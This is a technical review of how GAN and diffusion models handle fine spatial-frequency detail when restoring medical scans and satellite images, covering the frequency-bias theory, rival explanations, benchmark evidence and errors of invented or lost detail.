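# Reliability of generative models for denoising, gap filling and super-resolution in medical and satellite imaging

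## Fine detail, spatial frequency and the three restoration tasks

Image restoration is the recovery of a picture from data that are noisy, incomplete or too coarse. Medicine and Earth observation both rely on it because collecting better raw data involves trade-offs. A CT scan with less noise requires a higher X-ray dose, a complete MRI scan takes longer, and a satellite that covers the whole Earth every few days produces images with large pixels. Researchers increasingly use generative models for restoration. These are neural networks that learn from many example images what such images usually look like, and can then produce new ones.

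AI is already used for these tasks outside research. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices. Most are for radiology, including tools that reconstruct or enhance images and tools that interpret them. For satellite imaging, the European Space Agency's Φ-lab ran the OpenSR project from June 2022 to December 2025. The project produced open models for sharpening the free images from Sentinel-2, a satellite mission with 10 m pixels that revisits a place as often as every five days.

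The concern about fine detail comes from *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, 2020), which calls the applications at risk "detail-sensitive". Its examples were denoising, filling and super-resolution in medical and satellite images. The paper reports that GANs, one kind of generative model, learn fine structure less well than coarse structure. Its experiments used photographs of faces and bedrooms and computer-drawn snowflakes, so the concern about medical and satellite images began as an inference.

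### An image as a sum of waves

"Fine" has an exact meaning here. Every digital image equals a sum of waves, each one a set of parallel light and dark stripes that runs across the whole picture with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. For an image I of m by n pixels, the brightness at pixel (p, q) is

I(p, q) = (1/mn) Σ C(u, v) · exp[2πi(up/m + vq/n)]

where the sum runs over all the waves (u, v), and the complex number C(u, v) holds the strength and position of each. The Fourier transform is the calculation that finds these numbers from the pixels. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it completes per pixel, or per millimetre. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and slow shading. Edges, thin lines and texture need high ones.

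A pixel grid can represent spatial frequencies only up to half a cycle per pixel, the Nyquist frequency, because a wave needs at least one pixel for its crest and one for its trough. Finer patterns in the scene appear in the image as false, coarser patterns unless they are blurred away before sampling. This effect, called aliasing, causes the moiré seen in photographs of striped shirts.

Whether a structure is high-frequency therefore depends on the sampling. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal give the example of a bird whose feathers change from white to black 64 times across a picture. In an image 128 pixels wide, this pattern has a frequency of half a cycle per pixel, the highest the pixel grid can represent. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, its frequency is 1/16 cycle per pixel, well below that limit.

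The power of a wave is its strength squared, and the power spectrum gives the power at each spatial frequency, usually averaged over all directions. In natural images, power falls steeply as frequency rises. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Analysing The Spectral Biases in Generative Models*, it is roughly proportional to 1/f^α, where f is the frequency and α is about 2. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) puts the exponent between 2 and 3. Across an image 128 pixels wide, the slowest wave completes one cycle and the fastest completes 64. The slowest wave has about 4,000 times the power of the fastest if the exponent is 2, and about 260,000 times if it is 3.

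So an error measure that adds up plain differences in power is barely affected by errors in the finest waves. For this reason, *CSFlow* (2026), a paper on training image generators, compares spectra on a logarithmic scale. Noise also hides the finest waves first, because they are the weakest and ordinary random noise has the same power at every frequency. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, also from the FDA, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that the very highest frequencies in a typical medical scan are mostly noise.

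The power spectrum records the strength of each wave in an image but not its position. It therefore doesn't show where things are, and two images with quite different structures can have the same spectrum.

### What a pixel size allows

The Nyquist frequency in physical units is 1 divided by twice the pixel size. To test super-resolution, Kc and colleagues took CT slices with 0.48 mm pixels and downsampled them fourfold in each direction. The table gives the Nyquist frequencies for those slices and for Sentinel-2.

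| Image | Pixel size | Nyquist frequency | Finest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slice | 0.48 mm | 1.04 cycles per mm | 0.96 mm |
| CT slice after fourfold downsampling | 1.92 mm | 0.26 cycles per mm | 3.84 mm |
| Sentinel-2 image | 10 m | 0.05 cycles per m | 20 m |
| Fourfold super-resolution output | 2.5 m | 0.2 cycles per m | 5 m |
| Tenfold super-resolution output | 1 m | 0.5 cycles per m | 2 m |

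A 2.5 m output can thus show patterns with periods between 5 and 20 m, such as closely spaced houses or lanes, that the 10 m grid could not represent. In this fourfold step, the coarse image has one sixteenth as many pixels as the output, and therefore one sixteenth as many waves, so the model has to supply the other fifteen sixteenths. In a tenfold step, it has to supply 99 of every 100 waves. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), who attempted a tenfold step in *From Sentinel-2 to 1-m Imagery*, accept that most of the individual buildings, narrow roads and field boundaries in a 1 m output must come from what the model learned on other images.

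This limit applies to the period of a repeating pattern, so a smaller object can still affect the image. A bright shed 6 m wide brightens the 10 m pixel it stands in, but the measurement doesn't show the shed's outline or whether there are one or two sheds. Small pixels also don't guarantee fine resolution, because the optics may blur the scene before the sensor samples it. Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*, found that images from the VENµS satellite, which have 5 m pixels, appeared to have a coarser resolution than that.

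### Three tasks in one equation

A single equation covers all three uses. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, write it as

y = f(x) + e

In this forward model, x is the true scene, f is what the instrument does to it, e is noise and y is the recorded data. Restoration works backwards from y to estimate x.

In denoising, f leaves the scene intact and e is large, so the instrument has measured every pixel, but not accurately. Examples are reduced-dose CT, nuclear medicine with less radioactive tracer, and satellite images taken in weak light.

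In gap filling, f drops part of the data. In a satellite image, the missing part is often a patch of pixels under cloud. An MRI scanner records the Fourier transform of the slice line by line, rather than pixels, and skipping lines shortens the scan. Iagaru and colleagues write this f as M ⊙ F(x), where F is the Fourier transform and M is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies it point by point. In their test on brain scans, the mask simulated a scan eight times faster than a full one. It kept the 22 central lines, which hold the low frequencies, and only regularly spaced lines from the rest, so the model mostly had to fill in fine detail.

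In super-resolution, f blurs the scene and then keeps fewer pixels. Kc and colleagues write the coarse CT slice as X_L = (B ⊗ X_N)↓s, where X_N is the normal slice, B a blurring kernel and s the downsampling factor, though their experiments left out both blur and noise. Satellite researchers often make their coarse images with a similar formula. Chen and colleagues instead paired real Sentinel-2 images with sharper ones from the Chinese Jilin-1 satellites. The paired images differ in optics, color response and date, and they conclude that no fixed f turns one into the other. Tests with a known f may therefore make a method look better than it is.

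The tasks overlap in practice, since a fast MRI scan is both noisy and incomplete. In all three, many realistic images may fit the same measurement (the feasible set), because some changes to the scene do not change the noiseless data (the null space, when f is linear) and noise hides others. A restored image is consistent with the measurement if applying f to it reproduces y to within the noise. Consistency rules out many errors, but it does not determine which image in the feasible set is the true scene.

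### How the two kinds of model are trained

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns its input, which in the basic version is a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator takes in real and generated images and outputs, for each, a probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that its scores separate the two groups and adjusting the generator so that its own images score higher. To restore an image, the generator takes the measurement as its input in place of random numbers. In the CT model of Kc and colleagues it received the coarse slice X_L, and training minimized the average over many small patches of

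‖X_N − G(X_L)‖² − 0.001 · log D(G(X_L))

where G is the generator and D the discriminator. The first term is the squared pixel difference from the true slice. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the discriminator's score rises. The discriminator receives only a full-resolution image, without the coarse slice that produced it, so the second term rewards any output that resembles a CT slice. Only the first ties the output to the particular patient, and it needs the true slice, which exists in training but not in the clinic.

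A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Training starts from a clean image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε to give

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network takes in x_t and predicts ε, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the procedure starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats. Donike, Aybar and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery With Latent Diffusion*, adapted this to satellite images. They interpolate the 10 m image onto the 2.5 m grid, compress it with an encoder network, and attach the result to the noisy image at every step, so that the network learns to remove noise toward a fine image that goes with that coarse one. About 100 steps gave a good balance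 of speed and quality. Each run starts from different noise and ends in a somewhat different picture. Other methods take a diffusion model trained without any measurement and, between steps, push the image toward agreement with y through f.

With either kind of model, the measurement determines part of the image and the training examples supply the rest. Delfino and colleagues write that, in medicine, AI by itself cannot add information about the individual patient.

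### Invented detail and lost detail

When training examples lead a model to restore an image incorrectly, it can add a realistic structure that is absent from the scene (invented detail), or remove or smooth away a real one (lost detail).

Kc and colleagues show invented detail in an abdominal CT slice that their GAN had enlarged fourfold. The output has two loops of bowel where the original full-resolution slice has one continuous loop, and elsewhere it has a plaque-like spot that the original lacks. Neither error became clear until they compared the two images closely. The satellite model of Donike and colleagues similarly filled a forest with texture that looked highly realistic but did not necessarily match the real canopy, which is harmless for measuring forest area but not for counting trees.

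Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain MRI scan and reconstructed the image from incomplete data, once with a conventional method and once with a neural network. (The network was a U-Net, which is not a generative model in the sense above, but the same problem applies.) The lesion was visible in both images at fourfold acceleration but in neither at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image was so visibly poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, whereas the network's image looked good enough for a diagnosis. In one of Donike and colleagues' satellite scenes, a faint diagonal line across a field was almost completely lost in the coarse input, and the model did not restore it even over multiple runs.

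Many papers call such errors hallucinations, but they disagree on which errors count. Kc and colleagues include both invented and lost detail, which they call "additive" and "subtractive" hallucinations. Aybar and colleagues use the word only for invented detail and call lost detail omission. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses a narrower definition still and does not count blurring or missing texture as hallucination in itself. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

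Researchers often score restored images by PSNR and SSIM, and some, such as Chen and colleagues, also report FID. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel difference between a restored image and its reference on a logarithmic scale, where a higher score means a closer match. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two images and equals 1 when they are identical. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the features a trained network extracts from them. A lower FID means that the outputs as a group are more like real images, but it doesn't show whether each output matches its own scene. A restored image can score well on these measures even when a small structure is missing. In Delfino and colleagues' example, the network's eightfold image did not show the lesion,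 yet it had a smaller pixel error than the conventional fourfold image, which did.

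## Why convolutional GANs learn coarse structure better than fine detail

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal base their claim on a theorem about the filters inside a GAN's generator and on training experiments. They released the work in 2020 and a conference version in 2022, when GANs were still the leading image generators. They tested WGAN-GP (a simple design from 2017), PG-GAN (2018) and StyleGAN2 (2020). The results are therefore partly dated, but restoration models such as the CT network of Kc and colleagues still train against a discriminator.

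### How the generator limits fine detail

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of numbers, often 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixels beneath it by the filter's numbers and adds up the products. A GAN's generator starts from a very small grid of values and doubles its width several times until it reaches the size of the finished image. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal write one layer of such a generator as

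H_i(l+1) = b_i + Σ_c F_ic(l) ∗ Up(σ(H_c(l)))

Here the H_c(l) are the grids that enter layer l, σ sets their negative values to zero, Up enlarges them, ∗ slides the filter F across the result, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the numbers in F. The paper proves that, for almost any values of these numbers, a small enough change does not alter which entries σ sets to zero. So in a small training step, only the filters can improve the spectrum of the output.

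Each layer has its own Nyquist frequency. If the final image is D pixels wide, a layer with a grid d pixels wide can directly set only frequencies up to d/(2D) cycles per pixel. In a 128-pixel image, the 8-pixel layer reaches 1/32 of a cycle per pixel and the 64-pixel layer reaches 1/4. Frequencies above 1/4, which make up three quarters of the image's frequency components, depend on the full-size layers. Enlarging a smaller grid adds some power at higher frequencies by copying the coarse pattern there (a form of aliasing), but the generator has little control over these copies. Every layer can shape the low frequencies.

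The full-size layers are also the ones whose filters are smallest relative to the grid. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 numbers. On an 8 × 8 grid they determine the filter's response at 64 frequencies, and on a 128 × 128 grid at 16,384, so the responses at neighbouring frequencies cannot vary independently. To measure this dependence, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal treat the small filter as a full-size one in which everything outside a window of k by k entries is zero. Applying such a window smears the filter's spectrum, which mixes each frequency with its neighbours. If the frequencies of the full-size filter are independent, the correlation between two diagonally adjacent frequencies of the small one is

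|corr| = sin²(πk/d) / (k² sin²(π/d))

When the correlation is 0, training can change one response without affecting the other, and when it is 1, they always change together. For k = 5, the correlation is about 0.23 on an 8-pixel grid, 0.73 at 16 pixels, 0.93 at 32, 0.98 at 64 and 0.995 at 128. It falls to zero only when the filter is as large as the grid.

In its general form, this formula depends on the distance between two frequencies, not on how high they are, so fine and coarse patterns are equally hard to control within a single layer. The bias toward coarse structure arises because fine patterns can form only on the large outer grids, where the correlation is strongest, while coarse patterns can also form on the small inner grids.

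Making the network bigger helps less than one might expect. Consecutive filters act like one larger filter, and low frequencies always have the largest combined filter because they can pass through all the layers. Adding filters to the outer layers increases capacity for both coarse and fine patterns. In a trained WGAN-GP, the combined filters acting on the inner layers had much sharper spectra than those acting on the outer ones, as expected from this argument. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal nevertheless only hypothesize that filter correlation is the main cause. Correlated responses restrict what a layer can do but don't stop it from producing the right total power at high frequencies.

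### Experiments on faces, bedrooms and snowflakes

FID compares two sets of images at all frequencies at once. To separate the frequencies, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal introduced FID Levels, which filters the low frequencies out of both the real and the generated images, computes the FID, then raises the cutoff and repeats. Removing content from both sets should normally bring them closer together, so a rising FID means that the remaining finer content matches less well. They checked this by adding noise to one of two separate sets of real photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. As the cutoff rose, the FID fell when the noise was at low frequencies or spread over all frequencies, but rose when the same amount of noise was at high frequencies.

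For GANs trained on 128-pixel faces and bedrooms, FID rose as low frequencies were removed, while FID between two sets of real photographs stayed nearly flat. This result may depend on the measure, however. PG-GAN's developers had compared small patches of pixels at several scales and found similar performance at every scale. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal suspect that small differences between pixels become large ones in the features that FID uses. A simpler explanation also had to be ruled out, which is that the GANs may have had less to learn from at high frequencies because photographs have little power there.

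To test for a frequency bias, researchers multiplied every training image by cos(π(x + y)), which alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel in a chessboard pattern. This shift swaps the low and high frequencies, so the broad shape of a face becomes a rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. No information is lost, because the same multiplication restores the original. A GAN without a frequency bias should learn the shifted faces as well as the ordinary ones. The table gives the average FID over three training runs, computed after shifting the images back.

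| Training images | WGAN-GP | PG-GAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 20.97 | 8.66 | 6.08 |
| Shifted faces | 328.72 | 23.12 | 343.57 |
| Shifted faces, frequency-shifted generator | 20.70 | 17.91 | 7.17 |
| Bedrooms | 55.14 | 36.65 | 22.49 |
| Shifted bedrooms | 283.02 | 69.03 | 260.84 |
| Shifted bedrooms, frequency-shifted generator | 59.81 | 54.64 | 67.85 |

WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2 failed almost completely on images shifted so that their strongest content was at high frequencies. A scarcity of high-frequency content therefore can't explain the failure. The test is extreme, though, because few real images look like these. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph but tend to have opposite signs in a shifted one.

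The frequency-shifted generator in the table is Khayatkhoei and Elgammal's way of moving the bias. The generator first makes a picture in which low frequencies dominate, and a fixed multiplication then moves that content to a chosen frequency (u, v):

output = G_r · cos(2π(ux + vy)) − G_i · sin(2π(ux + vy))

The method needs two networks, G_r and G_i, because the spectrum of a single real-valued picture is symmetric around zero and cannot represent every band of frequencies. For the shifted datasets the target was (½, ½), where the sine is zero at every pixel, so the formula reduces to an ordinary generator followed by the chessboard multiplication. The generator was in effect making normal faces again, and StyleGAN2 recovered to 7.17, as expected. It is more informative that the discriminator guided the training well even though it still received shifted images, with their strong high frequencies.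 Khayatkhoei and Elgammal conclude that the bias lies mainly in the generator.

PG-GAN does not fit this account well. The theorem depends only on filter size and grid size, and all three models use filters a few pixels wide on grids up to 128 pixels. Yet when the face images were shifted, FID rose by about 14 points for PG-GAN and by more than 300 for the other two models. The frequency-shifted generator recovered only about 5 of PG-GAN's 14 points. If the generator's filters were the only cause, PG-GAN should have failed as badly as the others, and the shifted generator should have restored its performance almost fully. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal accept that other parts of each design can cause or affect the bias.

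They also added four small shifted generators to each GAN, aimed at frequencies around 1/16 of a cycle per pixel, and trained the combination on ordinary face images. Each small generator learned to produce mainly its own frequency band, although the training did not require this, and the FID Levels improved. Adding four unshifted generators instead improved them less. In the 2020 version, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal caution that the method exploits the bias and does not remove it.

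Large GANs nevertheless generate convincing hair and skin in images 1,024 pixels wide. The paper's explanation is that a strand of hair or a wrinkle covers more pixels at that size, so it no longer counts as high-frequency. To show that the bias remains, the researchers trained StyleGAN2 on 1,024-pixel images of Koch snowflakes, fractal outlines with prominent detail at both low and high frequencies. On average, the spectrum of the generated snowflakes matched that of the real ones much more accurately at low frequencies than at high ones. Sampling at high resolution therefore avoids the bias without removing it, and the larger networks take far more computation to train. This workaround is often unavailable in restoration, because the structures of interest may be only a pixel or two wide and no finer images of them exist.

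### Upsampling and the discriminator as rival causes

In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) had already compared real photographs with the output of five generative models and found that the finest content of the generated images was unusual. In the top quarter of the frequency range, the waves in real 1,024-pixel face photographs at first weakened with roughly the fourth power of frequency, while the strength of those in the generated images stayed nearly constant at the highest frequencies. Using two numbers that describe this part of the spectrum, the researchers could tell real images from generated ones with 99.2% accuracy.

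Images from these models had too much power at the very highest frequencies relative to the rest. This is consistent with a bias against learning those frequencies, because a model can produce plenty of fine content that is wrong. Dzanic and colleagues consider the filter correlations described by Khayatkhoei and Elgammal the most likely cause. They could also disguise a generated image, with no visible change, by rescaling its high frequencies to follow a real photograph's spectrum. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal answer that such a correction repairs only the power, and that information the GAN never learned cannot be recovered afterwards.

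In *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), Durall, Keuper and Keuper traced the problem to upsampling, the step that enlarges each grid. Transposed convolution, one common method, inserts zeros between the existing values and then applies a filter. The zeros create a full copy of the low-frequency spectrum in the high range, which the filter then has to remove. Interpolation, also common, fills the new positions from their neighbours, which suppresses high frequencies. Durall and colleagues tested both methods in a small network that halved photographs in size and enlarged them again. Transposed convolution added large amounts of high-frequency noise, and interpolation left the images blurred.

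Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, then changed only the last upsampling step in several GANs. With interpolation, 22 of 24 versions avoided the mismatch at the highest frequencies, while every version that inserted zeros had it. The filters in that last step were 3 to 7 pixels wide on a 128-pixel grid. The theorem gives correlations of 0.99 or more for filters of that size, yet the power spectrum could match that of real faces reasonably well. This is good evidence that the defect in the power of the fine waves is avoidable. It doesn't show whether those waves formed the right structures, because the test compared only average power.

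Khayatkhoei and Elgammal also object to the upsampling explanation because, if upsampling added no power at high frequencies, the filters after it would have nothing to shape into fine detail.

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the two halves of a GAN separately. For the generator, they removed the discriminator and trained PG-GAN's generator to reproduce ten given images by squared pixel error. One set of images was artificial, with two equally strong groups of waves at about a tenth and four fifths of the highest frequency. The outcome depended on the upsampling:

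- With bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbours, the generator learned the coarse group first and matched the fine one poorly throughout (PSNR 21.1).
- With nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats pixels, it also learned the coarse group first but eventually matched the fine one (30.7).
- With inserted zeros, it learned both groups at about the same speed (38.6), but tended to add a checkerboard pattern at the very highest frequency.

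Adding a loss on the log spectrum removed the checkerboard peak, so the filters could correct it once the training objective penalized it enough. The same loss helped less with bilinear interpolation, so a shortage of fine content may be harder to correct than an excess.

To test the discriminator without a generator, Schwarz and colleagues adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's feedback. The coarse and fine waves improved at about the same pace, but errors persisted wherever the waves were weak, at any frequency. In photographs, the fine waves are the weak ones, which gives the impression that the discriminator cannot detect fine detail.

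These findings partly conflict with the filter theorem. The generator with inserted zeros used small filters on grids of up to 64 pixels, where the correlation is already high, and still learned coarse and fine waves equally fast. The weakness of fine waves can't be the whole explanation either, because in the shifted datasets the fine waves were the strong ones, and two of the three GANs still failed on them. The tasks also differ, since reproducing ten images is much easier than learning the whole variety of a dataset.

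Upsampling may partly explain why StyleGAN2 did far worse than PG-GAN on the shifted faces. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation, while PG-GAN normally repeats pixels, and the result is consistent with the experiment on ten images. This explanation is only plausible, because the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would train one GAN on shifted images and change only the upsampling.

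Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, found almost the opposite fault in the discriminator. In their examples, a trained discriminator scored the high frequencies of an image the same as the whole image but scored the low frequencies differently, even though the low frequencies look much more like the original to a person. They conclude that the discriminator relies too heavily on fine mismatches and that the generator therefore learns coarse content less well. Filtering the high frequencies out of both real and generated images before they reached the discriminator improved one GAN's FID on CelebA by 42.5%.

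Both views of the discriminator may be right. Errors in fine detail may be easy to detect, even though the discriminator's feedback contains little information about how to correct them. Li and colleagues found that filtering did not worsen the fit at high frequencies. Filtering would still be a risky remedy for medical or satellite images, because the discriminator then gives no feedback on the finest structures. The cause of the bias remains unsettled. A 2025 ICLR Blogposts review still lists filter correlations and upsampling as the two main hypotheses.

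### Training that takes frequency into account

Disagreement about the cause has not prevented attempts at a cure. Durall and colleagues added a spectral loss to the generator's training. It compares the output's power spectrum, averaged over all directions, with the mean spectrum of 1,000 real images:

L = −1/(M/2 − 1) · Σ_i [R_i · log S_i + (1 − R_i) · log(1 − S_i)]

where M is the width of the image, and R_i and S_i are the power of the real and generated images at the i-th frequency, scaled to between 0 and 1. In their small test network, this loss could not correct the spectrum with one layer of 3 × 3 filters, or even with three. Three layers of 5 × 5 filters greatly reduced the error. Although they blame upsampling, this result is also what the filter theorem would lead one to expect, because larger filters have less correlated frequencies. The loss also made the training of two GANs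 more stable, with a lower and steadier FID.

Schwarz and colleagues evaluated a related remedy, a second discriminator that receives only the averaged spectrum. They used it to fine-tune StyleGAN2 and measured how accurately a classifier could tell real images from generated ones by their spectra (50% is chance). On images of dogs, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, but FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. On human faces, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%, and FID rose from 2.8 to 3.1. In the test on ten images, the second discriminator brought the spectrum much closer to the original but made the images worse. Very different images can satisfy the same spectral loss because the averaged spectrum leaves out both the directions and the positions of the waves.

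*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) uses GAN training to add fine detail to other models, by adding a discriminator to two diffusion models that work directly on pixels. Across 30,000 images per model, the share of power in the high-frequency band rose from 2.1% to 3.9% in one model and from 3.9% to 6.4% in the other. This agrees with Khayatkhoei and Elgammal's observation that a discriminator can guide a capable generator toward high frequencies, and it makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that GANs are bad at fine detail. However, the comparison was with natural images, and a larger share of high-frequency power does not show that the added detail is correct.

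*From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), a study of diffusion models, treats spectra with similar caution. It divides the power of the generated images by that of the real ones at each frequency, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. It uses the ratio as a diagnostic, mainly for comparing closely related models, and not as a standalone quality score.

### What GANs learn from medical images

Simulated medical images allow a more direct test, because their true statistics are known. In *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2 on at least 100,000 images of each of three kinds: the texture of mammograms, the speckle of ultrasound, and slices through virtual breasts. The generated images looked realistic and had the right distribution of grey levels. They also had the right autocorrelation, which measures how similar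 pixels a given distance apart are. Autocorrelation contains the same information as the power spectrum, so the GAN had learned roughly the right power at each frequency, although this comparison would barely reveal errors at the frequencies with the least power.

Kelkar and colleagues found the errors when they measured images one at a time. Some ligaments, the thin strands that run through the breast, were broken in the generated slices but not in the originals. The ratio of fatty to glandular tissue, which is related to cancer risk, should have fallen into four groups, one for each of four breast types, but the GAN missed or distorted many of these groups. When the training images contained two kinds of ultrasound speckle, the GAN did not reproduce the kind found in only 5% of them. FID was little affected by these errors and could settle at a low value while the medically relevant measures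 were still wrong.

Frequency bias could explain the broken ligaments, since a thin line needs many high-frequency waves in exactly the right positions, but it does not explain the missing breast types, which differ in overall composition. When half of the mammogram textures were sharp and half were blurred, the GAN failed to learn the coarseness of the blurred half. Frequency bias would suggest the opposite result, since the blurred half had less high-frequency content.

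In 2023, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine held a competition that repeated the breast test with many more models. *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes nine ranked entries, six based on GANs and three on diffusion models. All were trained on about 108,000 slices in which the ligaments were reduced to thin lines. The organizers measured more than 3,000 features of tissue shape, texture and brightness in 10,000 images from each entry. The ranking based on these features did not match the ranking by FID.

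All nine entries had faulty ligaments. In two diffusion entries the ligaments had sharp breaks, and in the other seven, including all the GANs, they faded gradually into the background. The two joint runners-up, both GANs, also turned a sharp, splinter-like pattern found in one type of breast into rounded blotches. A model that learns high frequencies poorly would be expected to make this kind of error. But the same two entries ranked first and second for texture. Each used a GAN for the image and a separate super-resolution network to refine it. The overall winner, a diffusion model, ranked eighth for texture.

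Eight of the nine entries also reproduced almost none of the variety among fatty breasts, a rare type that made up about a tenth of the training images, even when they generated about the right number of them. The challenge results support the view that thin structures are difficult for generative models, but they don't show that the difficulty is specific to GANs or that it comes from spatial frequency alone. Deshpande and colleagues, like Kelkar's group before them, used simulated anatomy rather than patient scans.

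### From generating images to restoring them

None of these experiments involved restoring an image. A restoration GAN starts from a measurement, which changes what it has to learn. In super-resolution, the coarse image already contains the low frequencies, so the generator mainly has to add the high ones, which Khayatkhoei and Elgammal found GANs learn worst. In denoising, the input also contains fine detail, mixed with noise. Many restoration networks have connections that carry the input straight to their last layers, so fine detail can reach the output without passing through the small inner grids. The theorem constrains these networks less, but the fine detail they add still depends on their small filters.

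Restoration GANs also usually train with a pixel loss, which itself favours coarse structure. The squared pixel error between two images equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared errors in all their waves. The finest waves are so weak that leaving them out adds very little to this sum. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, like Schwarz and colleagues, note that training on squared error therefore does little to correct weak waves. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal chose to study GANs partly because the GAN objective lacks this bias, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the filters.

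In a restoration GAN such as the CT network of Kc and colleagues, the two effects occur together. If such a network loses a small vessel, the cause could be the filters, the upsampling or the pixel loss, or the measurement may not have captured the vessel. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal's warning that fine detail is less reliable than overall shape is reasonable for restored medical and satellite images, but their experiments can't show how much of the problem is due to the GAN. Finding out would require training the same restoration network on the same scans with and without the adversarial term, then comparing the errors at each spatial frequency.

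## How diffusion models treat fine detail

The explanations for GANs don't carry over directly to diffusion models, which have no discriminator and refine a whole image over many steps, although many diffusion networks contain the same small filters. Their fine detail is still usually less accurate than their coarse structure. One reason is that the noise used in training hides weak waves, which usually carry the fine detail, long before it hides strong ones.

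### Why fine detail comes last

Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, compare each wave with the added noise by a signal-to-noise ratio. For frequency i at step t, it is

SNR_t(i) = ᾱ_t · C_i / (1 − ᾱ_t)

where C_i is the variance of that wave across the training images and ᾱ_t falls toward 0 as noise accumulates. Take a strong wave with a variance of 400 and a weak one with a variance of 0.1. They differ by a factor of 4,000, like the slowest and fastest waves in a typical 128-pixel photograph.

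| ᾱ | SNR of the strong wave | SNR of the weak wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 3,600 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.001 |

Signal and noise are equally strong when ᾱ = 1/(1 + C), which is 0.91 for the weak wave and 0.0025 for the strong one. On the original 1,000-step schedule, ᾱ reaches these values at about steps 90 and 770. Generation runs the steps in reverse, so the model forms broad shapes first and adds fine detail near the end to fit them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observed this order in a 1,000-step model, where the middle and high frequencies formed mainly in the final steps (*Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, 2025).

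The order is not a fault in itself, but weak waves also contribute very little to the training error. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrum Matching*, calculate how much squared error a simple linear estimate can remove at one frequency:

G = C · SNR / (1 + SNR)

At ᾱ = 0.5, this gives 399 for the strong wave and 0.009 for the weak one. A network can do better by using the rest of the image, but the imbalance also appeared in a trained model that works directly on pixels. Waves with frequencies below 0.1 cycles per pixel made up 3.2% of the total but accounted for 95% of the reduction in error, compared with predicting the average image of each class. Waves above 0.25 cycles per pixel made up 80% of the total and accounted for 1% of the reduction. Ning and colleagues consider this bias helpful because coarse shapes carry much of a picture's meaning, but it is less helpful when the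 important structure is a few pixels wide.

### Fast noising and the reverse step

Falck and colleagues argue that noise covers the fine waves so quickly that it causes a second problem. At each reverse step, the standard process, DDPM, draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian is a good approximation only if the noise added in one step is small compared with the natural variation of the signal, and for weak waves the noise is often too large.

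One example is a quantity that is always close to −1 or +1, to which one step adds noise with a variance of 4. Given the noisy value, the original could be near either number but was almost certainly not halfway between them. A single bell curve can't describe a distribution with two peaks, so sampling from that curve can produce values that hardly ever occur in real data.

The researchers measured the mismatch on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, at the step closest to the clean image. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.8 × 10⁻² at a high frequency and nearly 60 times smaller, 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, at a low one. Both values are small, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

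Their alternative, EqualSNR, gives the noise the same power spectrum as the training images. Every frequency then has the same signal-to-noise ratio at each step, and the model generates coarse and fine structure together. The divergence fell to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at the high frequency and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ at the low one.

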